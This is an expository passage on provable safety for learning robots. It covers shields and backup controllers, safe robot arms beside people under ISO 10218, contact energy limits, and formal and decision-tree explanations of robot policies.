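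Another approach is to learn the unknown part of the motion with a Gaussian process. This statistical model fits a curve to measurements and surrounds it with a band of uncertainty, which is wider where there is little data. Before each move, a recovery shield checks whether any state in the predicted band lies outside the region from which a backup controller could still stop the robot safely. If so, the backup controller takes over. On an unfamiliar floor, the cart would brake early at first, then wait longer to brake as it collected measurements.

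Feng and colleagues object that the band is reliable only if the engineer's initial assumptions about the curve's shape are right, and that these assumptions are nearly impossible to test. Their own method also needs assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the slope of a railway track can change, but an engineer can check that limit against a survey of the track.

### Replacing the model with a learned estimate

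Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model altogether. They train a second network, the cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost of each action, and use its estimates to enforce a budget. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It limits the average cost instead of the chance of an accident, and it depends on the critic's largest error Δ for any state and action:

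$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{budget} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.99 and the critic is never wrong by more than 0.1, the extra term is 20. The team set a cost limit of 10 for two simulated running robots, so even this rather accurate critic would guarantee only an average cost of 30 or less. Nobody knows Δ for a real critic either, since measuring it would require the correct answers.

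The method did much better than this bound suggests. Both running robots stayed under the limit throughout training. In two tasks where a simulated robot must drive past hazards to a goal, the method stayed below the limit on average, but the variation between training runs extended above it. The only method that consistently kept to the limit in those two tasks earned almost no reward. PROSH therefore looks useful for reducing accidents in training, but the shields with an explicit model are the better choice when an accident would injure someone.

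### Policies that depend on their shield

A shield that prevents every crash also keeps the policy from learning how bad a crash is. Suppose the cart gets a higher reward for arriving quickly. A policy that always proposes full speed can do very well, because the shield brakes at the last safe moment. If the shield then fails, the cart will drive into the wall, even though it never crashed in training.

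An engineer can discourage the policy from relying on the shield by adding a penalty whenever the shield intervenes. The penalty encourages the policy to brake by itself, although a large one may also make it avoid safe actions close to the limit. Testing the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off would show how much it relies on the shield.

Training without a shield doesn't reliably produce a safe policy. In Feng and colleagues' aircraft task, the unshielded policy still crashed about 25 times in 10,000 steps after training. It therefore makes sense to keep the shield on once the robot is in use, and to treat it as a part that must not fail. The shield's model also has to stay accurate as tyres and floors change.

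## How can a learning robot arm be kept safe beside a person?

A shield computed from a Markov decision process is hard to build for an arm that shares a workbench with a person, because nobody can supply reliable probabilities for what the person will do next. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, assumed only that a person can move in any direction up to a top speed. Their shield lets the arm move as long as it could still stop before the person could reach it.

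### A verified way to stop

The arm has six joints. Its policy picks a new goal every 200 milliseconds, while the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds:

1. The policy proposes a target angle for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from the current one.
2. A planner computes an intended trajectory, a smooth motion towards that goal.
3. The shield takes the next short piece of this motion and adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
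4. The shield computes two reachable sets: the space the arm will sweep through before it stops, and all the space the person's body could occupy by then.
5. If the sets don't overlap, the arm executes the short piece. If they do, it executes the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

The arm brakes much harder on the failsafe trajectory than in normal motion. A joint turning at 2 rad/s would take 1 second to stop at its normal limit of 2 rad/s², but only 0.2 seconds at the failsafe limit of 10 rad/s² (ignoring the time the braking takes to build up). A shorter stop gives the person less time to move, which keeps the reachable sets small.

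To make the comparison fast, the shield encloses every arm link and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

We can prove by induction that this works at every step. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some step it has a verified failsafe trajectory. If the next plan passes the check, the arm moves on with a new failsafe trajectory for its new position. If the plan fails the check, the arm brakes along the old trajectory, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm stopped. Either way, the arm still has a verified way to stop, so the same argument applies at the next step.

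Like other shields, this one works with an untrained policy. The arm chose its goals at random for the first 5,000 steps of training. The shield keeps checking new plans while the arm brakes, so the arm can speed up again as soon as a plan passes the check.

### How much space the arm needs

Suppose a person's hand moves at up to 1.6 m/s, and the arm needs 0.25 seconds to stop, during which its gripper travels 0.10 m. In the worst case, the hand and the gripper move straight towards each other. The hand covers 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m, so the gap shrinks by 0.50 m in total. A gap of 0.60 m therefore passes the check with 0.10 m to spare, but one of 0.45 m is 0.05 m too short, so the arm has to brake.

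The result is sensitive to the assumed values:

| Assumptions | Hand could cover | Gripper covers | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Hand moves at up to 2 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Sensors lag by 0.05 s and err by 0.03 m | 0.51 m | 0.10 m | 0.61 m |
| Arm moves at half the speed | 0.20 m | 0.025 m | 0.225 m |

The 0.60 m gap fails in the second and third rows. The last row assumes constant braking, so halving the speed halves the stopping time and quarters the stopping distance. At half speed the 0.45 m gap would pass easily, which is why an arm that slows early can keep working close to someone.

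Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s for the person's top speed, and a later version of the shield uses 1.6 m/s. Both figures come from the same edition of ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machinery.

### What the shield guarantees

The guarantee is that the arm will be standing still before it and a person touch. The person can still walk into the stationary arm, and the arm may never reach its goal. The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

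- no part of the person's body moves faster than the assumed top speed;
- sensors locate the whole body to within a known error, for example by motion capture;
- the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly (later versions allow a bounded error);
- the arm can brake as hard as the failsafe trajectory requires, even with a heavy load;
- a stopped arm is safe.

The last assumption suits an arm bolted to a table, though perhaps not one holding something hot. It fails for some other robots, such as a walking robot that could fall over if it stopped. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that work on arm safety often relies on features of a particular machine, such as its braking manoeuvres, instead of general tools.

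Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using the recorded motion of a person walking up to the table and turning a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random goals. Without the shield, it hit the person in about 20% of runs, and with the shield it never did so while moving. Both versions reached the goal in about 65% of runs. With the shield, about 10% of runs ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

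In the other experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded arm collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about 25% of later runs. It never learned to get past the person, but the shielded arm learned to go around. Each collision ended the run, so the shield probably helped by letting the policy train for longer.

Every run used the same recording, with the person's position shifted by up to 20 cm in each direction and the start delayed by up to a second. The success rates could therefore be quite different with other movements, but the proof doesn't depend on the recording.

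### Fewer emergency stops

Frequent hard braking is unpleasant to work beside and wears out the arm. Penalizing the policy for relying on the shield could reduce the braking, but the right size for the penalty is hard to find. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) reports that, in a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on interventions, while 0.1 made the policy avoid them but do worse at the task.

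They instead checked the whole of each proposed action, plus braking, before the arm began to move. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the program either tried random alternatives until one passed ("proactive replacement") or looked for a safe target near the original one ("proactive projection"). The ordinary shield remained in place underneath.

In a simulated task with a person nearby, replacement and projection both cut emergency stops from 2.5% of the policy's steps to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it very little. Replacement worked less well in the navigation tasks, where random alternatives often failed the check too. The team also ran the policies on a real arm and describes smoother motion and fewer interventions, but gives no counts.

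Braking along the planned path also helps policies that learn by imitating people, because it keeps the arm on the path the policy chose. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. A common kind of safety filter steers the arm away from an obstacle, often into positions that never appeared in the demonstrations. In simulation, the policies succeeded in 4% of runs on average with such a filter and 69% with braking along the path, or 72% when the braking filter allowed gentle contact.

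The results table lists 70% with the path-based filter switched off, so the filter itself barely reduced performance. But a different controller with no safety filter reached 91%, so the complete system still lost some performance. The team also used the method on a real arm to sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from a moving hand and feed someone with a fork.

### What the standards require

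The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the installation around it. The new edition takes in the rules for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration:

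- *hand-guided control*, in which a person leads the robot by hand;
- *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it;
- *power and force limiting*, in which contact is acceptable if it stays below limits for pain and injury.

Thumm and Althoff's shield is a form of speed and separation monitoring. The required distance between the person and the robot depends on how fast each can move and how long the robot takes to stop.

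*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for contact in the final draft of Part 2. The draft limits force, pressure or energy for each part of the body. It treats the first half-second of contact, when peak force matters most, separately from any clamping that may follow. A simpler mode treats contact as safe if the robot moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. An engineer should check these details against the published edition.

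The standard does not cover many of the robots that researchers have in mind. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or non-working adults. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition, also excludes medical and healthcare uses. An arm that feeds a patient would probably need to meet other rules, even if its designers borrowed these contact limits.

### Allowing gentle contact

A robot that must stop before every contact can't hand anything over. *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks, addressed this with a mode that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact, as *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) explains. The 2024 framework, called SARA shield, allows much faster contact by limiting the arm's kinetic energy instead. The condition for each arm link and body part is

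$$\text{no contact possible} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{energy of the arm} \le \text{limit for that contact}.$$

The limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the person against something, because a hand pressed against a surface can't give way. The formula *E* = ½*mv*² gives a rough idea of the speeds involved. The table uses an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which the team calculated for the contact point in one of its tests.

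| Contact | Energy limit | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt tool against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt tool against the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a free hand | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

At 0.25 m/s, the same mass has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for a sharp edge against a clamped hand. This supports the team's objection that the draft's simple speed limit does not make every collaborative robot safe.

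SARA shield uses reachable sets to check whether clamping is possible. It treats clamping as possible only if the person's reachable set touches both the arm and a fixed surface (or two arm links), the space between them is small enough to trap the body part, and the arm is moving towards the surface. Otherwise, it applies the limit for free contact.

To measure how much work the shielded arm could still do, the team recorded six people as they stacked blocks, solved a puzzle, drove screws and assembled parts. They then simulated the arm beside each recorded person and compared its progress with that of an unshielded arm.

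| Rule (with a blunt tool) | Progress compared with no shield |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| Allow contact, but always assume clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The real arm stood still during the recordings, so the participants weren't reacting to its movements. In a separate test, with a person working beside the moving arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7% and the stop-before-contact rule 55.9%. The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part in the second.

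The team tested the contact limits on instruments instead of people. A force-measuring device stood in for five body parts, and the team tested each part with four tool shapes, using five impacts per shape. A pendulum measured the energy of free impacts. No measurement exceeded its limit.

If contact is permitted, the arm may hit someone, and the proof guarantees only that the impact stays below an injury threshold, so the thresholds have to be right. The thresholds for sharp tools in free contact are based on the assumption that human skin behaves like the animal dewclaws in an earlier injury study. SARA shield limits only the initial impact, so a separate reaction has to release a clamped hand.

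The new guarantee also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a painful contact. If someone swings a hand at 1.6 m/s into an arm moving at 0.1 m/s, most of the impact speed comes from the person's motion, which the energy limit doesn't account for.

### Predicting people from camera images

Motion capture usually requires people to wear markers, which is impractical in most workplaces. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces motion capture with a pair of cameras and a neural network that predicts where each of the person's joints will be. It also replaces the worst-case reachable set with a smaller region that should contain each joint with a chosen probability.

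The method for sizing this region is called conformal prediction. For each joint, the network gives a predicted position and an uncertainty σ. The researchers run it on recorded motions that it did not train on and divide each actual error by σ. They then choose a value α that is at least as large as nearly all of these ratios. In use, the region is a sphere of radius

$$r = \alpha\,\sigma$$

around the predicted position. With 999 recordings and a permitted miss rate of 1%, α is the 990th smallest ratio. A miss rate of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 recordings.

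These regions were 7.6 times smaller in volume than those based on a maximum human speed, so the arm has to give way less often. But the guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and only if people move much as they did in the recordings. A monitor checks for unfamiliar images and poses, and uses earlier predictions instead when it finds them.

Thumm and colleagues put the chance of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. That is about one failure in 120 years of continuous operation, just inside the range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. They note that meeting this requirement is necessary but not sufficient for certification.

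The figure also assumes the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the arm's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for someone who worked there for the full hour would be about 26 times higher, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is well outside the range.

### People who adapt, err and differ

Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues argue in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) that verifying a complete system of people and robots is unrealistic. They see this as a reason to build formal models, because engineers who build one must write down what they assume about the person. The engineers can then see when a guarantee no longer applies and design the robot to cope when an assumption fails.

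The shields for robot arms fit a pattern called assume-guarantee reasoning:

$$\text{assumptions about the person} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{guarantee about the robot}.$$

Someone lunging to catch a falling part might move a hand at 3 m/s, faster than the assumed speed. In the 0.25 seconds the arm needs to stop, the hand would cover 0.75 m, more than the 0.60 m gap that passed the check. A monitor could detect the speed and trigger the brakes, but the hand would still reach the arm before the arm stopped.

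Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that operators cut corners and keep less distance as they get used to a machine. The 2022 shield's proof still holds when this happens, because it never assumes that people are careful, but a careless worker will make the arm stop more often. SARA shield is more vulnerable, since a careless worker is more likely to bump into the arm. The camera-based version relies on recordings that may no longer match how people move after months beside the robot. The SARA recordings lasted three minutes per task, too short to show any such change.

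Safety checks also have to account for differences between people. SARA shield uses the 95th percentile of human body measurements to determine whether a gap could trap a body part, so someone has to tell the system when a larger person is nearby. Otherwise it might wrongly treat a gap as too wide to trap anyone. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no model of a "typical" human exists and ask how far engineers should tailor models to individuals. Assuming one top speed for human movement is simple, but that speed has to be high enough for the fastest person in the room, which makes the robot more cautious around everyone else.

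Avoiding harmful contact is also one of the easier requirements to state. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the harder example of a rehabilitation robot that must keep a patient upright without helping so much that the therapy stops working. How much help is too much depends on the patient's ability, which may change during a day and over months of treatment. It can't be determined from the positions and speeds of the two bodies.

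## How can a proof show which sensor readings caused a decision?

Someone who works beside a robot will sometimes see it swerve or stop for no obvious reason and want to know what it was reacting to. Many tools score how much each sensor reading mattered, but these scores are estimates and can be wrong. A verifier can instead find a set of readings that guarantees the same action whatever the other sensors measure.

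### Readings that force an action

Suppose a policy *N* receives the readings $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ and picks action *a*. A set *E* of readings is a formal explanation of that choice if, for every possible input *x*,

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = a.$$

A set of sensor readings *E* explains a decision if every input that matches the original on those readings leads to the same action. Researchers often call such a set an "abductive explanation" or, as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes, a "sufficient reason". To check a candidate set, a verifier such as Marabou fixes the readings in *E*, leaves the others free and searches for an input that leads to a different action. If no such input exists, *E* is an explanation.

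The full set of readings always passes this test, but it doesn't help anyone understand the decision. A greedy algorithm therefore starts with the full set and tries to drop one reading at a time.

The toy policy with two ReLUs shows how this works. It scores its two actions as

$$\text{forward} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F - 0.2) + 0.1\,G, \qquad \text{left} = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - 0.1).$$

At *F* = 0.3, *L* = 0.9 and *G* = 0.5, forward scores 0.25 and left scores 0.8, so the robot turns left.

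| Reading to drop | What could happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *G* (goal distance) | Forward scores at most 0.3, and left still scores 0.8 | Drop *G* |
| *L* (left distance) | At *L* = 0, left scores 0 and forward at least 0.2, so the robot drives on | Keep *L* |
| *F* (front distance) | At *F* = 1, forward scores at least 1.6 and left 0.8, so the robot drives on | Keep *F* |

The explanation is {*F*, *L*}: with these distances in front and on the left, the robot turns left however far away the goal is.

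The guarantee holds only for these exact values of *F* and *L*, so it doesn't cover a front reading of 0.29, for instance. An ordinary verification query can cover a range of readings by proving that the toy policy turns left whenever *F* is at most 0.3 and *L* is at least 0.5.

### One decision can have several explanations

At *F* = 0.9, *L* = 0.15 and *G* = 1, the toy robot drives forward. If the greedy algorithm tries to drop *L* and *G* first, it can drop both and returns {*F*}, because forward scores at least 1.4 and left cannot exceed 0.9. If it tries to drop *F* first, it succeeds and returns {*L*, *G*}, because the distant goal alone gives forward 0.1, while left scores only 0.05.

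Both explanations are *minimal*, meaning that each stops working if any reading is removed. Only {*F*} is a *minimum* explanation, one with the fewest readings possible. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that a single decision can have several minimal explanations.

Two correct explanations of the same decision can leave very different impressions. A bystander who hears that the robot drove forward because the way ahead was clear will probably be satisfied. It is just as true that the robot drove forward because there was little room on its left and the goal was far away. This explanation is longer, but an engineer would learn more from it, because it means that the robot would have driven forward even with an obstacle touching its front.

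A contrastive example is a set of readings that could change the action if they changed while the others stayed the same. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes formal explanations as answers to "why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "why not?". In the forward decision, changing a single reading could not have made the robot turn left, but changing *F* and *L* together could (to show an obstacle ahead and open space on the left), and so could changing *F* and *G*.

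Every explanation must include at least one reading from every contrastive example, which makes it a hitting set of those examples. If it left out all the readings in a contrastive example, those readings could vary and change the action. For the contrastive examples {*F*, *L*} and {*F*, *G*}, the minimal hitting sets are {*F*} and {*L*, *G*}, which are the two minimal explanations. Likewise, the minimal hitting sets of all the explanations are the minimal contrastive examples.

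This gives programs another way to find a minimum explanation. Small contrastive examples are often easy to find because neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes. A program can collect all of them and then compute the smallest hitting set.

### Explaining several steps together

A person may also ask why a robot took a whole sequence of actions. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define an explanation of *k* steps as a set of readings $E_t$ for each step *t*. Together, these sets must force every action in the run. For all possible inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$,

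$$\Big(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k-1} T(x_t, N(x_t), x_{t+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{i \in E_t} x_{t,i} = v_{t,i}\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} N(x_t) = a_t.$$

*T* is the transition rule, which states which readings can follow which after a given action.

The easiest approach is to explain each step separately and combine the results. The combined explanation is correct but often much too large. Suppose the toy robot turns left by 90 degrees, so its old left distance becomes its new front distance. It starts at *F* = 0.3, *L* = 0.9 and *G* = 0.5, turns left, and then drives forward because the new front distance is 0.9. Separate explanations use three readings: *F* and *L* for the first step, and the new *F* for the second. But the old *L* determines the new *F*, so the two readings from the first step are enough to force both actions.

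The TurtleBot's "sliding window" has the same effect: after a turn, only one of the nine inputs is new.

Bassan and colleagues compared four methods:

- *One-shot* search joins *k* copies of the network and explains them as a single large network. Each query can take exponentially longer as the number of copies grows.
- *Independent* search explains each step separately and ignores the transition rule.
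- *Incremental* search starts with every reading fixed and drops readings from the first step, then the second, and so on. By the time it reaches a step, it has already guaranteed the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network.
- *Reversed* search collects contrastive examples and computes their smallest hitting set. It takes a change that would alter one step's action and works backwards to see whether earlier readings could produce it. In the 90-degree example, the new front distance can't change unless the old left distance does, so the program adds the old left distance to the contrastive example. It discards any change that no earlier reading could produce.

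The team tested these methods on agents that move around a 10-by-10 grid and on TurtleBot policies. The grid agents had eight inputs and two layers of eight units, and the TurtleBot policies had two layers of 32 units. The team used 931 grid runs of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot runs of up to eight steps. Each search could take up to three hours per step in the run.

| Search | Grid: average size | Grid: average time | Grid: finished | TurtleBot: average size | TurtleBot: average time | TurtleBot: finished |
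|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one-shot | 33 | 304 s | 98% | 6 | 1,084 s | 91.2% |
| Minimal at each step, independent | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% | 24 | 1 s | 100% |
| Minimal, incremental | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% | 6 | 764 s | 97.1% |
| Minimum, one-shot | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% | 6 | 2,228 s | 27.1% |
| Minimum at each step, independent | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% | 17 | 77 s | 100% |
| Minimum, incremental | 7 | 1,396 s | 17.9% | 6 | 637 s | 28.8% |
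| Minimum, reversed | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

The averages cover only searches that finished, so rows with many timeouts cover a different set of runs. The transition rule still clearly makes explanations smaller. A TurtleBot run had about 34 inputs on average. The quickest independent search kept 24 of them, too many to explain much, while reversed search kept only five. In one eight-step grid run, five of the 64 inputs forced the whole path: part of the agent's position at the start and a single sensor reading at the sixth step.

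An average of 267 seconds is acceptable for an engineer investigating an incident, but too long for a robot answering a bystander's question. The TurtleBot runs also consisted only of turns, except possibly for the last step. When a robot drives forward, its next readings depend on the shape of the room, so the transition rule would probably let a program drop far fewer of them.

### How often do heuristic explanations hold up?

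LIME and SHAP are popular heuristic methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, and SHAP divides the credit for the output among the readings using a formula from game theory. For each run, Bassan and colleagues took each method's top-ranked readings, using the same number as in the formal explanation, and checked whether they were enough to force the actions.

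For single decisions, the readings LIME selected were sufficient in 15% of grid cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and those SHAP selected were sufficient in 2% and 23%. For runs of two to five steps, neither method's selections were sufficient in more than 2.1% of cases, and for longer runs they were never sufficient.

This test is very hard because neither LIME nor SHAP is designed to find a sufficient set, and each may choose only as many readings as the smallest explanation contains. A single wrong choice therefore means failure. For the toy robot's forward decision, a method would fail if it ranked *F* second instead of first. It would have been useful to measure how many extra readings each method needed before its set was sufficient.

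Anchors and SIS are a fairer comparison because they look for sufficient sets, though they use samples instead of proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked both methods' explanations on 100 images from each of three collections. The Anchors explanations were sufficient for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs. SIS did worse on all three.

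But Anchors took less than two seconds per image, while the formal method took between two minutes and nearly three hours. An explanation also fails the check if it has even one exception, however rare.

### Readings that could never occur

The phrase "whatever the other sensors had measured" includes combinations of readings that no real room could produce. In the TurtleBot experiments, a free beam could take any value from 0.2 to 1 at any step, subject only to the sliding window. A reading may therefore stay in an explanation because of a counterexample that the robot will never encounter, which makes the explanation longer than it needs to be.

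Many recent methods limit how far each free reading can move from its original value. For the toy robot's left turn, the limit determines the answer:

| Each free reading may change by | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|
| Any amount | {*F*, *L*} |
| At most 0.3 | {*F*} |
| At most 0.1 | No readings needed |

The last row is correct but hardly useful to someone who asks why the robot turned, because it shows only that the robot would have turned left for any similar readings. An explanation may be short because the range of readings is narrow, so anyone who reports a short explanation should also give the range.

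*Hard to Explain* (2024) proposes adding a constraint that limits the query to realistic inputs. For a wheeled robot, this constraint would have to describe which combinations of distances real rooms can produce. If it left out thin obstacles such as table legs, the explanation could fail near a table.

Another solution is a probabilistic explanation, which allows exceptions as long as the action stays the same with at least a chosen probability. If *L* and *G* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, fixing *F* = 0.3 alone makes the toy robot turn left 65% of the time, which meets a threshold of 60% but not one of 90%. Like the violation rate, this percentage depends on the readings the robot encounters in use.

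### Larger networks and longer explanations

A greedy search needs one query per reading, which is manageable for nine readings but slow for an image with thousands of pixels. It also guarantees only a minimal explanation. To find a minimum one, a program has to determine whether some small set of readings has no counterexample. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than checking a single candidate. Probabilistic explanations allow exceptions, but *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that finding one of a given size is also intractable for neural networks in general.

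The 2025 method by Bassan and colleagues saves time by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network. For each score, the merged network gives a range that always contains the original network's score, so any explanation that works for the merged network also works for the original. If a set fails only because of the merging, the program splits some merged units and tries again. The method cut the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for photographs and 56% for traffic signs.

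Dropping many readings at once would be even faster, but a program can't safely drop every reading that passes a test on its own. In the toy robot's forward decision, it could drop *F* or *L* but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding up the most that changing each reading could take off the chosen action's lead. In that decision, forward leads left by 1.45. Changing *F* could reduce the lead by up to 1.4, *L* by up to 0.85 and *G* by up to 0.1. Changing *L* and *G* together could reduce it by at most 0.95, so the program can drop both at once and keep *F*.

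These sums are exact for the toy policy because each reading contributes separately to the difference between the scores. Researchers can build full-sized networks this way too. Finding minimum explanations is generally difficult, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* identifies these "additive" networks as an exception. In an ordinary network the readings interact, so FAME uses linear bounds instead, and it may keep readings it could have dropped.

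Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a leading exact method, on small changes to images. For one traffic-sign network, FAME kept 322 features on average and took 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ kept 338 and took 185 seconds. For another, FAME was about ten times faster but kept 333 features, compared with 313 for VeriX+. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

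Few people could make sense of a list of more than 300 features, although a program can highlight them on the image. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists explanations too large for people to take in as one of the field's main problems. Probabilistic explanations are one attempt to shorten them.

### Forcing an action and causing it

A formal explanation shows that certain readings were enough to produce an action. People who ask what caused the action often want to know what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation of the toy robot's left turn could be that the robot would have driven on if the front distance had been 0.6 instead of 0.3. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that such explanations are usually shorter and easier to understand, because they omit everything that stayed the same, and that they reflect how people think about causes.

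The two approaches can give different answers. When the toy robot's readings were *F* = 0.9, *L* = 0.15 and *G* = 1, changing any one of them would not have stopped it from driving forward. Someone who tested one reading at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though the front distance alone was enough to force the action. It seems best to give an engineer both the explanations and the contrastive examples, since the program can derive either from a complete list of the other.

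For agents in discrete worlds, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses an exact search to find the connected region of states around the current one in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that would alter the action. The region covers neighbouring states as well as the current one, while an ordinary formal explanation covers only exact values. The team also used these regions to track how policies changed during training, from erratic behaviour to more stable decisions. To use the method on a robot with continuous sensors, an engineer would first have to round the readings to discrete values.

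*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) addresses why a run went well or badly, which none of these methods explains. It makes random changes to a policy's actions and measures their effect on the total reward. An engineer might discover from this that a robot failed because it turned too late, which a list of sensor readings from a single decision wouldn't show. But because the method learns from sampled runs, its answers don't have the guarantee of a formal explanation.

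A person might also reject an explanation that is formally correct. If the toy robot drives into a box at *F* = 0.1, *L* = 0.15 and *G* = 1, the only minimal explanation is that the left side was tight and the goal was far away. The proof confirms that these two readings were enough to make the robot drive forward, but they don't justify driving into the box.

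## Can a policy or its safety rules be put in a form people can read?

A formal explanation covers a single set of sensor readings. Predicting how the robot would act in other situations requires a readable version of the whole policy, usually a decision tree. The tree applies yes-or-no tests to the sensor readings, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf that specifies an action.

The toy policy with two ReLUs shows what such a tree looks like. With the goal as far away as possible (*G* = 1), two tests come close to what the network does:

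1. If the left distance *L* is below 0.2, drive forward.
2. Otherwise, if the front distance *F* is above 0.4, drive forward.
3. Otherwise, turn left.

This tree chooses the same action as the network for 92% of the combinations of *F* and *L* between 0 and 1. They disagree near the network's boundary between the two actions. Part of that boundary is diagonal, but each test in the tree compares only one reading with a threshold, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with steps. More tests would make the steps smaller and the match closer.

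The network's worst fault is now easy to see. The first rule sends the robot forward without checking the front distance at all.

### Learning a tree from a trained network

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then a tree to imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

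1. Run the network and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step is necessary because the tree makes mistakes, and these take it to states that the network never visited.

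VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action costs a lot. If *V*(*s*) is the reward the network can expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward it can expect after taking action *a* there, the weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a cart has to balance a pole. When the pole is nearly upright, the right push leaves an expected reward of 100 and the wrong push leaves 99, so the weight is the difference, 1. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push leaves 0, so the weight is 100. VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often when it trains the tree. A small tree has few tests, and the weights concentrate them on states where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

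A decision tree trained only to agree with the network as often as possible can earn little reward. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the network guides an agent left along a corridor and through an opening just before the end, where it collects a reward. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the opening and earns nothing, while a tree that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a nearly equal reward at the other end.

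In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to play perfectly, while the same kind of imitation without weights needed 7,967.

### Why a tree is easier to verify

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of readings, and the robot takes the same action throughout that box. To check a rule about single decisions, a program only has to test whether any leaf with the forbidden action has a box that overlaps the range in the rule. A tree with 500 leaves needs at most 500 such checks, while checking even a small neural network can involve billions of cases.

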